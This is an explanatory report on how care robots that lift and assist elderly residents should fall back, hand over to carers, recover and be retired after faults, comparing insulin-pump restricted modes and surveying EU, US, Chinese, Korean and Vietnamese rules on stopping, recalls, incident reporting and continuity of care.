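A backup controller keeps the robot from doing something dangerous in the next few seconds, but someone also has to plan what happens after that. The ARC-2 proposal by Eide and Holt sets out six steps:

1. The robot loses its normal permissions and changes to a simpler way of working with defined safety margins.
2. It reduces its speed and independence to the minimum needed to reach a safe stopping point.
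3. It completes the current action as far as that point, for example by returning the patient to a supported position.
4. It asks a qualified person to take over, and tells them what state it is in, what went wrong and what they need to do.
5. If nobody takes over in time, it makes a controlled stop.
6. If it breaches a hard limit, such as the limit on force, it may have to make an emergency stop at any point.

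Before the robot starts work, someone must specify who is qualified to take over, how long the robot will wait for them and what it does if nobody comes. Eide and Holt give no times for the steps, because the times depend on the task and they have no data. They have not tested the sequence, even in simulation.

The stops use the three categories in IEC 60204-1, the machinery standard, which have very different effects when the machine is holding someone.

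| Category | What the machine does | Effect with the resident in its arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power immediately | Brakes may hold her in mid-air; without brakes, the arms may drop |
| 1 | It slows down under control, then loses power | The stop is gentler, but she may still be left hanging |
| 2 | It slows down under control and keeps its power | The arms can hold her and still lower her, if the controller works |

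Eide and Holt say the choice of category should be based on a risk assessment, not a default. Category 2 is usually best in the middle of a lift, and category 1 is best once the person is in bed and the robot's arms are clear of her. Category 0 suits an empty robot that is about to hit someone, but it is a bad response when an arm is pressing on the person's ribs, because the arm locks in place and keeps pressing. Their sixth step therefore needs an exception so that a robot holding someone relieves the pressure first.

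In *Does A Loss Of Social Credibility Impact Robot Safety?*, Menon and Holthaus describe the Care-O-bot 4, a research robot that can carry food and drinks. Its laser sensors, two emergency buttons and a wireless control can each cut the torque to its joints. They warn that after a failure an arm may be stuck in an unpredictable position and spill what it is carrying, such as a tray of hot liquid. The spill could scald someone, and if a robot were holding a person when it failed, she could fall.

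A robot can sometimes avoid stopping. Stefanakos describes a York robot that, when its path is blocked, may look for another route or ask the person to move. He reports that it pauses only if neither works, and that his team tested this with a real robot in a home-like setting. The robot was moving around people, not lifting them, but this is one of the few graded responses that researchers have tried on an assistive robot.

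### A fault during the transfer

Suppose that at two in the morning the resident asks to get up. The robot has just lifted her off the mattress when its camera and a second sensor give different distances to the wheelchair. The times below are invented, and the example assumes that the robot has the separate backup controller and force sensors described above.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2:00:00 | The backup controller takes over and ignores the camera. The robot may now only put her down. |
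| 2:00:01 | It halves its speed and says, "I'm putting you down now." |
| 2:00:05 | It starts to retrace its movements back to the bed, using the joint angles it recorded on the way up. |
| 2:00:40 | Its force sensors show that the mattress is carrying her weight. It slowly draws its arms out. |
| 2:01 | It stops its arms and cuts their power, but leaves its speech and the fall alarm on. It calls the first carer. |
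| 2:04 | The first carer hasn't answered, so it calls the second, who accepts. |
| 2:44 | The second carer arrives, checks her for injuries and helps her to the toilet. |

Retracing the movements does not always work. When Miller and colleagues' robot replayed recorded movements with a mannequin, they sometimes failed. The resident may also have shifted her weight or put an arm over the edge of the bed, so the robot needs force sensors as well as a recording.

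This timetable changes the order of Eide and Holt's steps, in which the robot stops only if nobody takes over in time. Once she is in bed, there is no reason to leave the arms powered for 40 minutes. The stop should apply only to the arms, because a controlled stop of the whole robot would silence the voice asking her to wait and could disable her fall alarm.

If the second carer doesn't answer either, the robot should keep calling, trying the operator's night manager at 2:07 and then a neighbour with a key or an emergency telecare service at 2:10. If nobody has agreed to come by 2:15, or if she is hurt or keeps trying to get up, the robot should call the emergency services.

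Software can enforce deadlines of this kind. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes through meals and exercise at a rehabilitation centre. A rule can require an action within a certain time and name another action if the first doesn't happen. They tested the system in simulation and on a real robot, and it followed the rules with almost no delay. This shows that a robot can obey such rules, but not that the rules are right. Under one rule, the robot suspends the exercises and alerts a nurse if the patient has a physical problem, but the rule includes no further action if no nurse comes.

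Talking to the resident while she waits may also work less well over time. Menon and Holthaus cite research in which people found a robot's reminders irritating when it repeated them often, used a mechanical voice or interrupted at a bad moment, and they warn that users may then ignore the robot or switch it off. If the robot tells her every two minutes to stay in bed, she may stop listening before the carer arrives.

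In the worst case, the robot can't lower her. It should then hold her still, with the power on, and immediately call the emergency services and the nearest neighbour, without trying the carers first. Motors can overheat and batteries can run down, so the robot also needs brakes that work without power and a manual release that lets an untrained person lower her gently. Many powered hoists already have such a release.

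She can't safely be left hanging for 40 minutes, so handing over to a human is not a workable fallback during the lift. The robot has to be able to put her down without help. If any single fault could stop it from doing that reliably, the operator should not let it lift her at night unless someone who can help is in the building.

### How insulin pumps fall back

Millions of people with diabetes rely on insulin pumps, and some already have a restricted mode that people use every week. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose and the pump adjusts the insulin to match. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which is harmful over hours and days, but too much can cause confusion, unconsciousness or death much sooner.

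The Omnipod 5 is an insulin pump that sticks to the skin. When it has received no glucose readings for about 20 minutes, it keeps delivering background insulin but stops adjusting it to the user's glucose. It uses either the background rate that the user and doctor have preset or a rate based on the user's recent needs, whichever is lower. The user then has to check their glucose with a finger prick, work out doses for meals and corrections, and restore the connection or replace the sensor.

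This is a good restricted mode because it continues the part of the treatment that can't safely stop, errs on the less dangerous side when it lacks information, and leaves the rest to someone who is always present. The same approach wouldn't work for the resident, because a robot has no standard way to lift her without seeing her, and she can't take over the lifting herself.

A fallback needs settings that still suit the person. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* states that all existing automated systems return to the user's preset background insulin rate when they fail. Background insulin makes up about 30 to 50% of a person's daily total, and the need for it can change in ways that doctors don't expect. If the preset rate is wrong, the person may have high or low glucose for as long as the fallback lasts. While the automatic mode works, nobody may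 notice that the old setting no longer suits the person. A list of on-call carers could also go out of date without anyone noticing.

People regularly use the fallback for a small part of the time. In *Real‐World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, children and adolescents on another pump spent 94.0 to 96.6% of the time in automatic mode over six months. They were out of automatic mode for an average of about 50 to 85 minutes a day, though faults may not have caused all of it.

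A wrong sensor reading can be more dangerous than a missing one, as a hospital trial of the Omnipod 5 shows. *Automated Insulin Delivery with Remote Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Hospitalized Patients* followed 18 people for a total of 96 days. The system was in automatic mode for a median of 95% of the time, and very low glucose was rare. But one person's sensor read between 75 and 175 mg/dL too low on two consecutive scheduled checks. With such errors, a true level of 250, well above the usual target of 70 to 180, would have looked like something between 75 and 175. That reading would not have caused the pump to give more insulin or enter its restricted mode. Staff found the error because they also tested the patient's blood, which provided the kind of second measurement that a touch sensor would provide for the robot.

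These studies report overall results without separating out the hours spent in fallback, so they give little information about how people fare during it. Selection criteria can also hide problems with the fallback. *Long‐Term Performance of Two Systems for Automated Insulin Delivery in Adults* (Fisker, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) compared two other systems in 139 people, but included only those whose sensors were active at least 85% of the time, which left out the people who probably needed the fallback most. The evidence from insulin pumps therefore shows that a restricted mode can work in daily life, but not how often it fails.

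### The people behind the fallback

The person who answers a robot's call for help is as much a part of the safety system as the backup controller. In *Expect the Unexpected*, Honig and Oron-Gilad (2021) imagine an 85-year-old woman whose robot stops recognising obstacles at a shopping mall. The robot's self-test finds nothing wrong, and it is carrying bags that she can't lift. They write that many robot services would leave her to get help from customer service and a technician. Honig and Oron-Gilad would also involve her daughter, a security guard, experienced users and other robots of the same model, and they stress that someone has to arrange this in advance.

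The robot's design limits what these people can do. A guard has to be able to push it into a storeroom, and a daughter can't take it home if it is too heavy to lift into her car. A carer must be able to roll it away from the resident's bed if it stops working. Honig and Oron-Gilad argue their case but don't test it, and they leave open what a robot may tell a stranger about its user.

An operator needs to know how often its carers actually answer. Suppose a robot spends 30 nights in restricted mode and calls for help once on each of 15 nights. If one carer is on call and answers 90% of the time, the chance that at least one call goes unanswered is 1 − 0.9<sup>15</sup>, or about 79%. With two such carers it is about 14%, and with three it is 1.5%. These figures assume that the carers miss calls for unrelated reasons. If all three use the same mobile network, a single failure could make them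 all unreachable.

The carer should first hear where the resident is, whether she is hurt and whether the robot is still holding her. The carer then needs to know what the robot can't do, when the resident last took her medicine, how to get in and whether a second person is coming. A message reading "fault 27, unit offline" may be accurate, but it doesn't help a carer who is driving there at night.

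The operator should hold drills for working without the robot. Every few months, a supervisor could put the robot in restricted mode without warning the carers, stay with the resident, and time how long help takes to arrive. The carers should also practise moving a person by hand, since they may have lost the skill or the strength. None of the sources on care robots reports testing such drills, but they are still worthwhile because they can reveal problems such as a dead phone or a lost key.

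Some spare equipment is cheap, such as a commode beside the bed, which can make a 40-minute wait less distressing and shorten the distance she tries to walk. A manual hoist costs more and doesn't help if it takes two people to operate and only one comes. A spare robot is the most expensive, and it may have the same fault if it runs the same software.

Staff are likely to cost more than equipment. Suppose a night carer costs $200 a night, or $73,000 a year. If 20 residents share her, that is $3,650 each. Sharing works when the robots break down at different times. If a bad update impairs all 20 at once, about ten residents will need her on the same night, and most of them will wait for hours. The operator therefore needs an agreement with another agency to send extra carers on such nights, and should count its price as part of the cost of the robots. Honig and Oron-Gilad warn that money spent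 on responding to failures is no longer available for preventing them. But if an operator saves money by having nobody on call, residents will have no carer to help them when their robots are impaired.

### A standard for failing safely

Manufacturers can draw on IEEE 7009-2024, a general standard for the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, which the engineering association IEEE (2024) published in July 2024. It is intended to give developers, users and regulators a practical baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms, but it is not specific to care robots.

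In *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Wallace, who chairs the group that wrote the standard, describes it as a framework of requirements available to anyone for free. The standard comes with a list of 505 sources. Most are systematic reviews, and only 70 are individual empirical studies. Wallace cautions that a listed source didn't necessarily influence the standard.

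In an earlier description of the project, IEEE promised clear procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system fails, "on a scale from weak to strong". The summary of the published version no longer mentions the scale. Neither the summary nor Wallace's introduction lists specific requirements, such as a separate sensor or a maximum waiting time. A family told that a robot meets IEEE 7009 would therefore need to ask the manufacturer which requirements it tested and how.

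A second standard, IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, would be closer to the resident's problem because it is meant to cover how to intervene when a system in use behaves abnormally. IEEE approved the project in November 2024, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still listed the standard as forthcoming in June 2026.

### Returning to service

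Once an engineer has repaired the camera, the operator has to decide how the robot gets its lifting function back. Eide and Holt want restrictions to begin automatically but require people to approve their removal, because a needless restriction is usually easier to undo than an injury. They propose a sequence for recovery:

- In shadow mode, the robot plans each action but a person has to confirm anything consequential before the robot does it.
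- In a supervised trial, it works by itself while someone watches, for a fixed period and a fixed set of tasks.
- An audit then examines the records, the cause of the fault and the repair before the robot regains its permissions.
- If it had lost its certificate altogether, it must also pass the full certification again.

The new tests must cover the failure that led to the suspension. For the resident's robot, that means lifting a weighted dummy from a plain white sheet in a dim room. Outside care, ISO's (2024) standard for automated road vehicles also includes procedures for resuming operation after a vehicle has stopped to reduce risk.

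The supervised trial can't replace tests on a dummy, because the resident gets up only about 15 times a month. It is useful for learning what those tests can't show, such as whether she is now afraid of the robot. It should take place at night, when the fault appeared, which means paying a carer to be there.

Eide and Holt give a good reason to make recovery possible. Operators who believe a suspension is permanent have an incentive to hide faults. Nobody has tested this sequence with a care robot either. It could also be so slow that the resident spends weeks in restricted mode, so each stage needs a deadline as well as a standard to meet.

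### Retiring a caregiver for good

Eventually the robot will be too worn to repair, or the manufacturer will stop supporting its software. ARC-2 covers suspension and recovery but has no plan for retiring the robot. No source here reports a test of such a plan for care robots, so the proposals below are based on analogies, mainly to a doctor who leaves a practice and has to help patients find another doctor.

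The manufacturer should say at the time of sale how long it will support the robot, and give notice well before support ends. A fixed notice period, such as 90 days, is too short if a replacement takes six months to arrive. The operator should therefore start the notice period on the day a replacement is available, unless keeping the old robot has become more dangerous than having none. If the manufacturer goes bankrupt, there may be nobody to give notice or run its servers. Basic functions, such as reminders and the fall alarm, should be able to work without the servers for a while.

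The old and new caregivers should overlap. The new robot could begin with daytime lifts while a carer is present, and the old one could continue at night until the new one has proved reliable. But overlap can also cause mistakes, such as the resident taking her tablets twice because both robots reminded her. One named robot or person should therefore be responsible for each task at any given hour, and everyone involved should know which.

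The new robot needs records of the resident's current medicines, how she prefers to be lifted, when she usually gets up, and any injuries or near misses. It should not simply copy the old robot's settings, because a lifting height that suited the old robot's arms may be wrong for its own. The old medicine list may contain an unnoticed error, so a nurse or pharmacist should check it before the new robot uses it. The operator should then keep anything an injury investigation may require and delete whatever else it no longer needs from the old robot, especially recordings from the resident's bedroom.

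When a companion app is withdrawn, its users need time to prepare as well as a replacement. Users have grieved when a company changed or closed their companion app without warning. The company should announce the closing date, explain what will happen to the conversations and let users keep a copy. It should not use the final weeks to sell them another subscription. Someone who depends on the companion for most of her conversation will also need people to talk to, so a carer or relative should begin visiting before the last day.

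Dementia makes a planned goodbye harder, because a resident who forgets each explanation may be upset again every time she hears it. Her carers could introduce the new robot gradually, keep familiar features such as a voice or a song, and tell her the truth briefly when she asks where the old one has gone. They should also watch how she eats, sleeps and responds to the new robot over the following weeks, since she may be unable to say that she misses the old one.

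## What do law and technical standards require?

Many of the steps a careful operator takes to deal with a caregiver's failure, such as holding drills or running an old robot alongside its replacement, are voluntary. Laws do impose duties to make systems interruptible, monitor them, suspend or recall them, report incidents, compensate injured people and, more rarely, keep care going. Which duties apply depends mainly on what the manufacturer sold the system as, and hardly at all on how much people rely on it.

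### High-risk systems in the EU

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. A system can qualify as high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants or recognising emotions from faces and voices. It can also qualify if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by a product law listed in Annex I and needs certification by an independent body. Lifting someone out of bed is not an Annex III purpose, so a lifting robot can be high-risk only as a product.

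| Care system | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Automated insulin pump | Yes, because device law requires independent certification |
| Lifting robot sold as a medical device | Only if its risk class requires independent certification |
| Lifting robot sold as a machine | Possibly, but the duties will come through machinery law |
| Reminder robot sold without medical claims | Usually not |
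| Companion chatbot | Usually not, unless it infers emotions from the user's face or voice |

EU device law puts ordinary patient hoists in its lowest risk class, so manufacturers usually certify their own. If a manufacturer can place a lifting robot in the same class, the robot won't be high-risk, but a companion that reads moods from faces will be. The European Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

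The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act. It defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or one whose failure endangers people or property. The preamble excludes functions intended solely for user assistance or convenience. Camera software that guides a robot's arm towards a person's body should still count as a safety component, even if the manufacturer describes it as assistance or convenience, because its failure endangers that person.

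The Omnibus also postponed the duties on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with Annex III purposes and from 2 August 2028 to products, including medical devices, as the National Law Review notes. A manufacturer that has sold one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without complying until it significantly changes the design. A lifting robot launched in July 2028 could therefore be sold to private households for years without meeting the new rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

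The Omnibus moved machines to a section of Annex I where only a few of the AI Act's provisions apply directly. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, explains that this in practice excludes them from the Act's technical obligations. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus requires the Commission to carry over the design requirements, quality management, record-keeping, monitoring and incident reporting, but not Article 20 (corrective action by manufacturers) or Article 26 (the duties of professional operators). The Machinery Regulation already requires manufacturers to correct or recall unsafe machines, but it doesn't regulate the care homes that use them. The AI Act's duty to suspend a risky system may therefore never apply to a care home whose lifting robot is legally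 a machine. In December 2025, the European Commission (2025) also proposed changing how Annex I lists medical-device law, as part of a plan to reduce the burden of device rules.

### Device law in the US and companion rules in China

In the United States, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect how the body works. Insulin pumps and powered patient lifts qualify, so a robot sold to lift patients probably would too. Since 2016, the statutory definition has excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosis or treatment. A companion that offers conversation therefore normally falls outside device law, but a chatbot sold to treat depression doesn't. Medicine reminders are close to the boundary, and the FDA has generally chosen not to enforce device rules against software that only prompts people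 to follow a dosing schedule.

The robot in New Hampshire that reminds Brian Marquis to take his medicine could be outside medical device law, although he depends on it more than many patients depend on a device. A robot like this is usually a consumer product, so the Consumer Product Safety Commission can order its manufacturer to repair it, replace it or refund the price. A chatbot on a telephone may be neither a medical device nor a consumer product, which would leave its regulation mostly to the states.

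China has written rules specifically for AI companions, which took effect on 15 July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*). They cover services offered to the public that imitate human personality, thinking and communication to provide continuous emotional interaction (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). Latham & Watkins, a law firm, reports that the authorities were concerned about emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users. If the resident's robot also kept her company, these rules might cover its conversation but not its lifting.

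### Making interruption possible

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires the manufacturer of a high-risk system to give the people overseeing it a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state, and the phrase refers to the system, so a robot that froze with the resident in its arms might satisfy the wording. A court could well decide otherwise, because manufacturers must also reduce risks to people's health. Perez points out that no public authority has the power to use this stop. That power belongs to the people whom the professional operator assigns to oversee the system.

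Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust throughout their life, and to withstand errors and faults as far as possible. Manufacturers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. They may achieve robustness through redundancy, which may include a backup or fail-safe plan, so a separate controller for lowering the resident is optional. Neither article applies to any care system yet.

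ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, dates from 2014. It excludes medical devices, industrial robots, toys and robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres per hour. It therefore doesn't cover a lifting robot sold as a medical device, even though it sounds like the most relevant standard. Like IEEE 7009, it is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. ISO has been preparing a new edition that covers service robots more generally, so a buyer should check which edition a certificate names.

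Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in only seven: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the EU law, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a running system. The Californian requirement applies when a company that licenses a system modifies it so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, and does not address the safety of people receiving care. None of the seven specifies the order of steps in a stop or the conditions for restarting.

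This count depends on what he included. He counted thirteen American statutes on companion chatbots separately, and counting them as one would raise the share with binding requirements from 18% to 25%. He also left out laws on activities that existed before AI, and his list contains no medical-device or machinery law, though these laws provide some of the most useful powers for care robots.

### Monitoring

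Article 72 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout the systems' lifetime. This monitoring must be proportionate to the risk. Eide and Holt designed their ARC-2 proposal partly to meet this duty. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan.

Article 72 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone its chapter. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply yet, so it probably binds no manufacturer of a care system today. Manufacturers of medical devices already have a similar duty under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. In the United States, device manufacturers must record and investigate complaints, and the FDA can order further surveillance of some higher-risk devices.

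Article 26(5) will require professional operators to monitor their systems too, but on the basis of the manufacturer's instructions. Perez objects that this gives an operator no independent way to find a risk the manufacturer missed. If the instructions for the resident's robot recommended a monthly camera test in good light, an agency could follow them exactly and never find a fault that appears in dim rooms. Perez proposes giving operators access to the manufacturer's testing procedures, which would at least show the agency that the manufacturer had not tested the robot in dim light.

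A family that runs its own robot has no duties under Article 26, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. This exemption is fair to the family, but it leaves nobody at the scene with a legal duty to notice the fault.

### Suspending and recalling

Several laws require someone to correct or stop a dangerous system, or let an authority order it:

| Rule | Who must act | Trigger | In force in October 2026? |
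|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 | Manufacturer | Reason to think that the system breaches the Act | No |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Professional operator | Reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk | No |
| US device law | Manufacturer, on an FDA order | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Yes |
| China's 2026 measures, Article 24 | Provider of a human-like service | Discovery of a major security threat | Yes |
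| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | Developer, provider or user, at a government agency's request | Imminent harm to someone's life or body | Yes |
| Vietnam's AI law, Article 12 | Developer or provider; an authority can also require it | A serious incident | Yes, with a grace period for older systems |

Under Article 20, the manufacturer must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, which leaves some room for a partial measure. Article 26(5) is less flexible because it requires the operator to "suspend the use of that system" and doesn't provide for suspending one function. Read literally, it could require an agency to switch off the resident's fall alarm along with the lifting. The agency could argue that the robot no longer presents an unacceptable risk once it has stopped lifting. A regulator should accept that argument,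 but the article is unclear on this point.

Perez describes the EU's system as a chain of notifications. The operator informs the manufacturer or distributor and the authority, and the manufacturer informs its distributors and other operators, but nobody has to confirm that the robot has stopped. An agency that puts its own name on a high-risk robot takes over the manufacturer's legal duties. The original manufacturer must then give the agency information and technical access, but the Act requires this for certification, not for stopping the robot. The agency could therefore be required to disable a robot that only the original manufacturer can disable.

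The American rules on recalls deal most directly with the choice between the two harms. Most recalls are voluntary, but if there is a reasonable probability that a device will cause serious harm or death, the FDA can order its manufacturer to stop distributing it and to notify health professionals and facilities. After giving the manufacturer a chance to be heard, the FDA can also order a recall. Under the statute, it can't order a recall from individual patients, who must be notified of the risk, or from hospitals or nursing homes if it finds that removing the device would be riskier than leaving it in use.

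Congress wrote those limits in 1990, when taking a device away from a patient meant collecting it. A manufacturer can now disable the resident's lifting function remotely. It would normally have to report the change to the FDA within ten working days if the purpose was to reduce a health risk. But the limits apply to the FDA's recall orders, not to the manufacturer's own decisions, so a patient who depends on a device has the least protection against losing it when the manufacturer acts alone.

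Korea's rule lets anyone asked to carry out an emergency shutdown refuse for good cause. A care home could argue that it has good cause if the robot is holding a resident. China's Article 24 lets a provider limit functions instead of stopping the service, and requires it to store the records. Perez mentions no duty to find other help for the users. Article 30 lets regulators order the service stopped if a provider refuses to correct a violation.

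The thirteen American chatbot statutes, from twelve states, require operators to disclose that the user is talking to a machine and to refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but none requires them to end a conversation. Georgia, Connecticut and Washington also forbid chatbots from discouraging a user who wants to take a break. The PAUSE Act, a California bill that did not become law, would have required a chatbot to stop conversing after a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange. This would have stopped the chatbot from making the crisis worse, but a user with nobody else to talk to would have had to wait for the moderator's review.

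### Reporting

Article 73 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to report a serious incident involving a high-risk system within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. For medical devices, manufacturers instead report injuries under device law, which already applies. Device law also covers incidents that might have led to serious harm, while the AI Act covers only those that did. If a carer catches a resident as the robot drops her, only device law would clearly require a report.

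In the United States, device manufacturers usually have 30 calendar days to report a death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction, but only five working days if the problem needs urgent action to protect the public. Nursing homes and home health care groups must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days, but families do not have to report them. The manufacturer of a consumer robot must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard.

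Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires an operator to report a serious incident first to the manufacturer and then to the authority. Perez proposes that the operator report to both at once. That seems right, because the manufacturer has a financial interest in how people interpret the incident, and reporting to both at once would take the operator almost no extra work.

All these rules concern harm that a system causes, and they don't clearly cover harm that results from deliberately withdrawing it. If the resident breaks her hip on the way to the toilet because an agency has suspended the system's lifting, the agency may not have to report the injury under device law. Reporting rules therefore add to the imbalance in evidence between harm caused by a system and harm caused by its withdrawal. A regulator could correct this by asking operators to report serious injuries in the weeks after a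 suspension, whatever their cause.

### Compensation

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but normally has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them.

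The new directive treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise after the sale if they come from something within its control, such as a bad update or the failure to supply an update needed for safety. If an update caused the camera fault, the manufacturer could not defend itself by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory. It may escape liability if it offered a repair that the owner never installed.

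Two other provisions would help someone like the resident. When technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect if the claimant shows that it is likely. If a product is meant to prevent harm, courts must consider its failure to do so when they decide whether it is defective. This would make it easier to bring a claim over a fall alarm that had silently stopped working.

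Liability is much less clear when a manufacturer disables a function and someone falls as a result. Under the EU directive, the injured person would have to show that the robot failed to provide the safety people are entitled to expect, and the manufacturer would reply that it disabled lifting to make the robot safer. The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so ordinary grief over a discontinued companion would not qualify. In the United States, state law governs most claims of this kind, and someone who relied on the service might sue under the rules for those who undertake to protect another person. In both places, a manufacturer can predict its liability for a bad lift more easily than for suddenly withdrawing a service, which gives it a reason to switch robots off too readily.

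### Keeping care going

Article 10a of the EU's Medical Device Regulation is the nearest thing to a law on withdrawal. It requires manufacturers to give notice when they expect to interrupt or discontinue the supply of a device, other than a custom-made one, and can reasonably foresee serious harm or a risk of it, according to the text reproduced in a flowchart by BVMed, a German association of medical-technology companies. The duty has applied since 10 January 2025. Manufacturers must normally give at least six months' notice to the national authority and to the distributors and health institutions they supply directly, according to *Availability of MD and IVD*, a notice from Luxembourg's health authorities on santesecu.public.lu.

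The notice gives hospitals and authorities time to plan, but the manufacturer doesn't have to provide a substitute or write to patients at home. The article refers to supply, so it may not cover a company that stops updating robots it has already sold or shuts down their servers. A narrower US rule requires manufacturers of certain critical devices to warn the FDA of interruptions before or during a public health emergency.

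China's measures come closer to covering the end of a service. Article 10 requires providers to plan the security requirements for termination, and Article 20 requires them to notify users before the service ends. Such a notice could have helped users of the companion app Soulmate prepare. But Perez's summary gives no minimum notice period, and a woman with dementia may not understand a message on a screen.

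Perez argues that neither continuity law nor the AI instruments require an organisation to keep essential services running during an AI-related interruption. He cites American rules on health data, the electricity grid and banking, which require plans for emergencies and recovery but not the capacity to deliver the service without AI. His claim is convincing for these rules, but none of them concerns social care.

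Care law already requires more. In England, registered care providers must give safe care and deploy enough suitably qualified staff to meet people's needs, with no exception for when a robot breaks down. Under the Care Act 2014, if a registered provider can no longer operate because its business has failed, the local authority must temporarily meet the needs of the people it served, including those who pay for their own care. In the United States, nursing homes that take part in Medicare or Medicaid must have sufficient nursing staff around the clock and an emergency plan that covers continuity of operations. A home that is closing must normally give 60 days' notice and plan where its residents will go.

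So Perez is right that these laws don't specifically require a service without AI, but a care home that relied on robots at night would probably still break the law if it left residents in bed when the robots failed. His claim applies best to organisations outside care regulation, such as a manufacturer, a chatbot company or a firm that rents robots to families without registering as a care provider. If the manufacturer went bankrupt, the English rule on failed businesses would not apply, because the manufacturer was not the registered provider. The local authority might still have to arrange care for someone whose needs it was already responsible for meeting.

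### A duty to provide a minimum service

Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum level of service, defined for each sector, during an AI-related interruption. A hospital, for example, would have to be able to triage patients but not to restore all its normal services. He also wants the supervising authority to have its own plan, so that it can act without the systems it may order stopped.

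In care, the minimum could include food and water, essential medicines, help getting to the toilet, changes of position for people who can't move, and a way to call for help. Each would need a time limit. Existing care law mostly leaves inspectors to judge whether staffing is sufficient. A time limit would let an operator test its fallback and let a family see whether the fallback had failed.

The main argument for the duty is that operators save money by removing the fallback, while residents are left in bed when the robots stop. Families can't easily correct this by choosing a better operator, since they don't see the fallback until they need it. A reliable minimum would also make it easier to stop dangerous robots, because a regulator can suspend the robots of 10,000 residents on weaker evidence if it knows those residents have other help.

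Cost is the most obvious objection. Manufacturers already complain about Article 10a's much lighter duty to give notice. Medtech Insight's *Legal Overview Of MDR's 'Overly Broad And Vague Article 10a'* reports a German law firm's view that a literal reading would impose "a massive administrative burden" on all manufacturers. Providing a night carer costs far more than giving notice. At the invented price used earlier, sharing one carer among 20 residents adds $3,650 a year to each resident's care.

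The more serious objection is that some people would lose their robots because of the price. Using the resident's invented risks again, we can suppose that each robot is out of action for ten nights a year. Under the duty, it switches to restricted mode on those nights and a carer is on call, whereas it would otherwise stop.

| Situation | Expected injuries per person per year |
|---|---|
| Robot without a guaranteed fallback | 355 × 0.05% + 10 × 4% ≈ 0.58 |
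| Robot with a guaranteed fallback | 355 × 0.05% + 10 × 1% ≈ 0.28 |
| No robot and no other help | 365 × 4% = 14.6 |

The duty prevents 0.3 injuries a year for each person who keeps the robot. If a share x of users lose theirs because of the cost, the average with the duty is about 0.28 + 14.3x injuries per user per year. The average without the duty is 0.58, so the duty would cause more injuries than it prevents if it priced out more than about 2% of users, or one in 48.

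That calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that people who lose their robots get no other help all year. Few people could keep living alone while injuring themselves more than once a month, and most would move to a nursing home or in with relatives. If their new care left them with one injury a year, the duty would reduce total injuries as long as fewer than about 42% of users lost their robots, though many of those who moved would also lose their homes. The case for the duty therefore depends less on its price than on what other care is available to people who can't afford it.

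Public money could remove much of this objection. A local authority could pay for a shared team of night carers wherever robots filled a gap in care, while an agency that had replaced its carers with robots would pay for its own cover. In a remote village that no team could reach quickly, the minimum might have to be a neighbour with a key, a manual hoist and training to use it.

A duty to provide fallback care could also make operators slower to suspend a faulty robot if the duty began only when they declared the robot impaired, because they could save a night's wages by not declaring it. The law should instead require operators to arrange and test the fallback before the robot starts work, and to use it whenever someone's need goes unmet, whatever the reason. Most of the cost would then be the same whether or not the operator suspended the robot.
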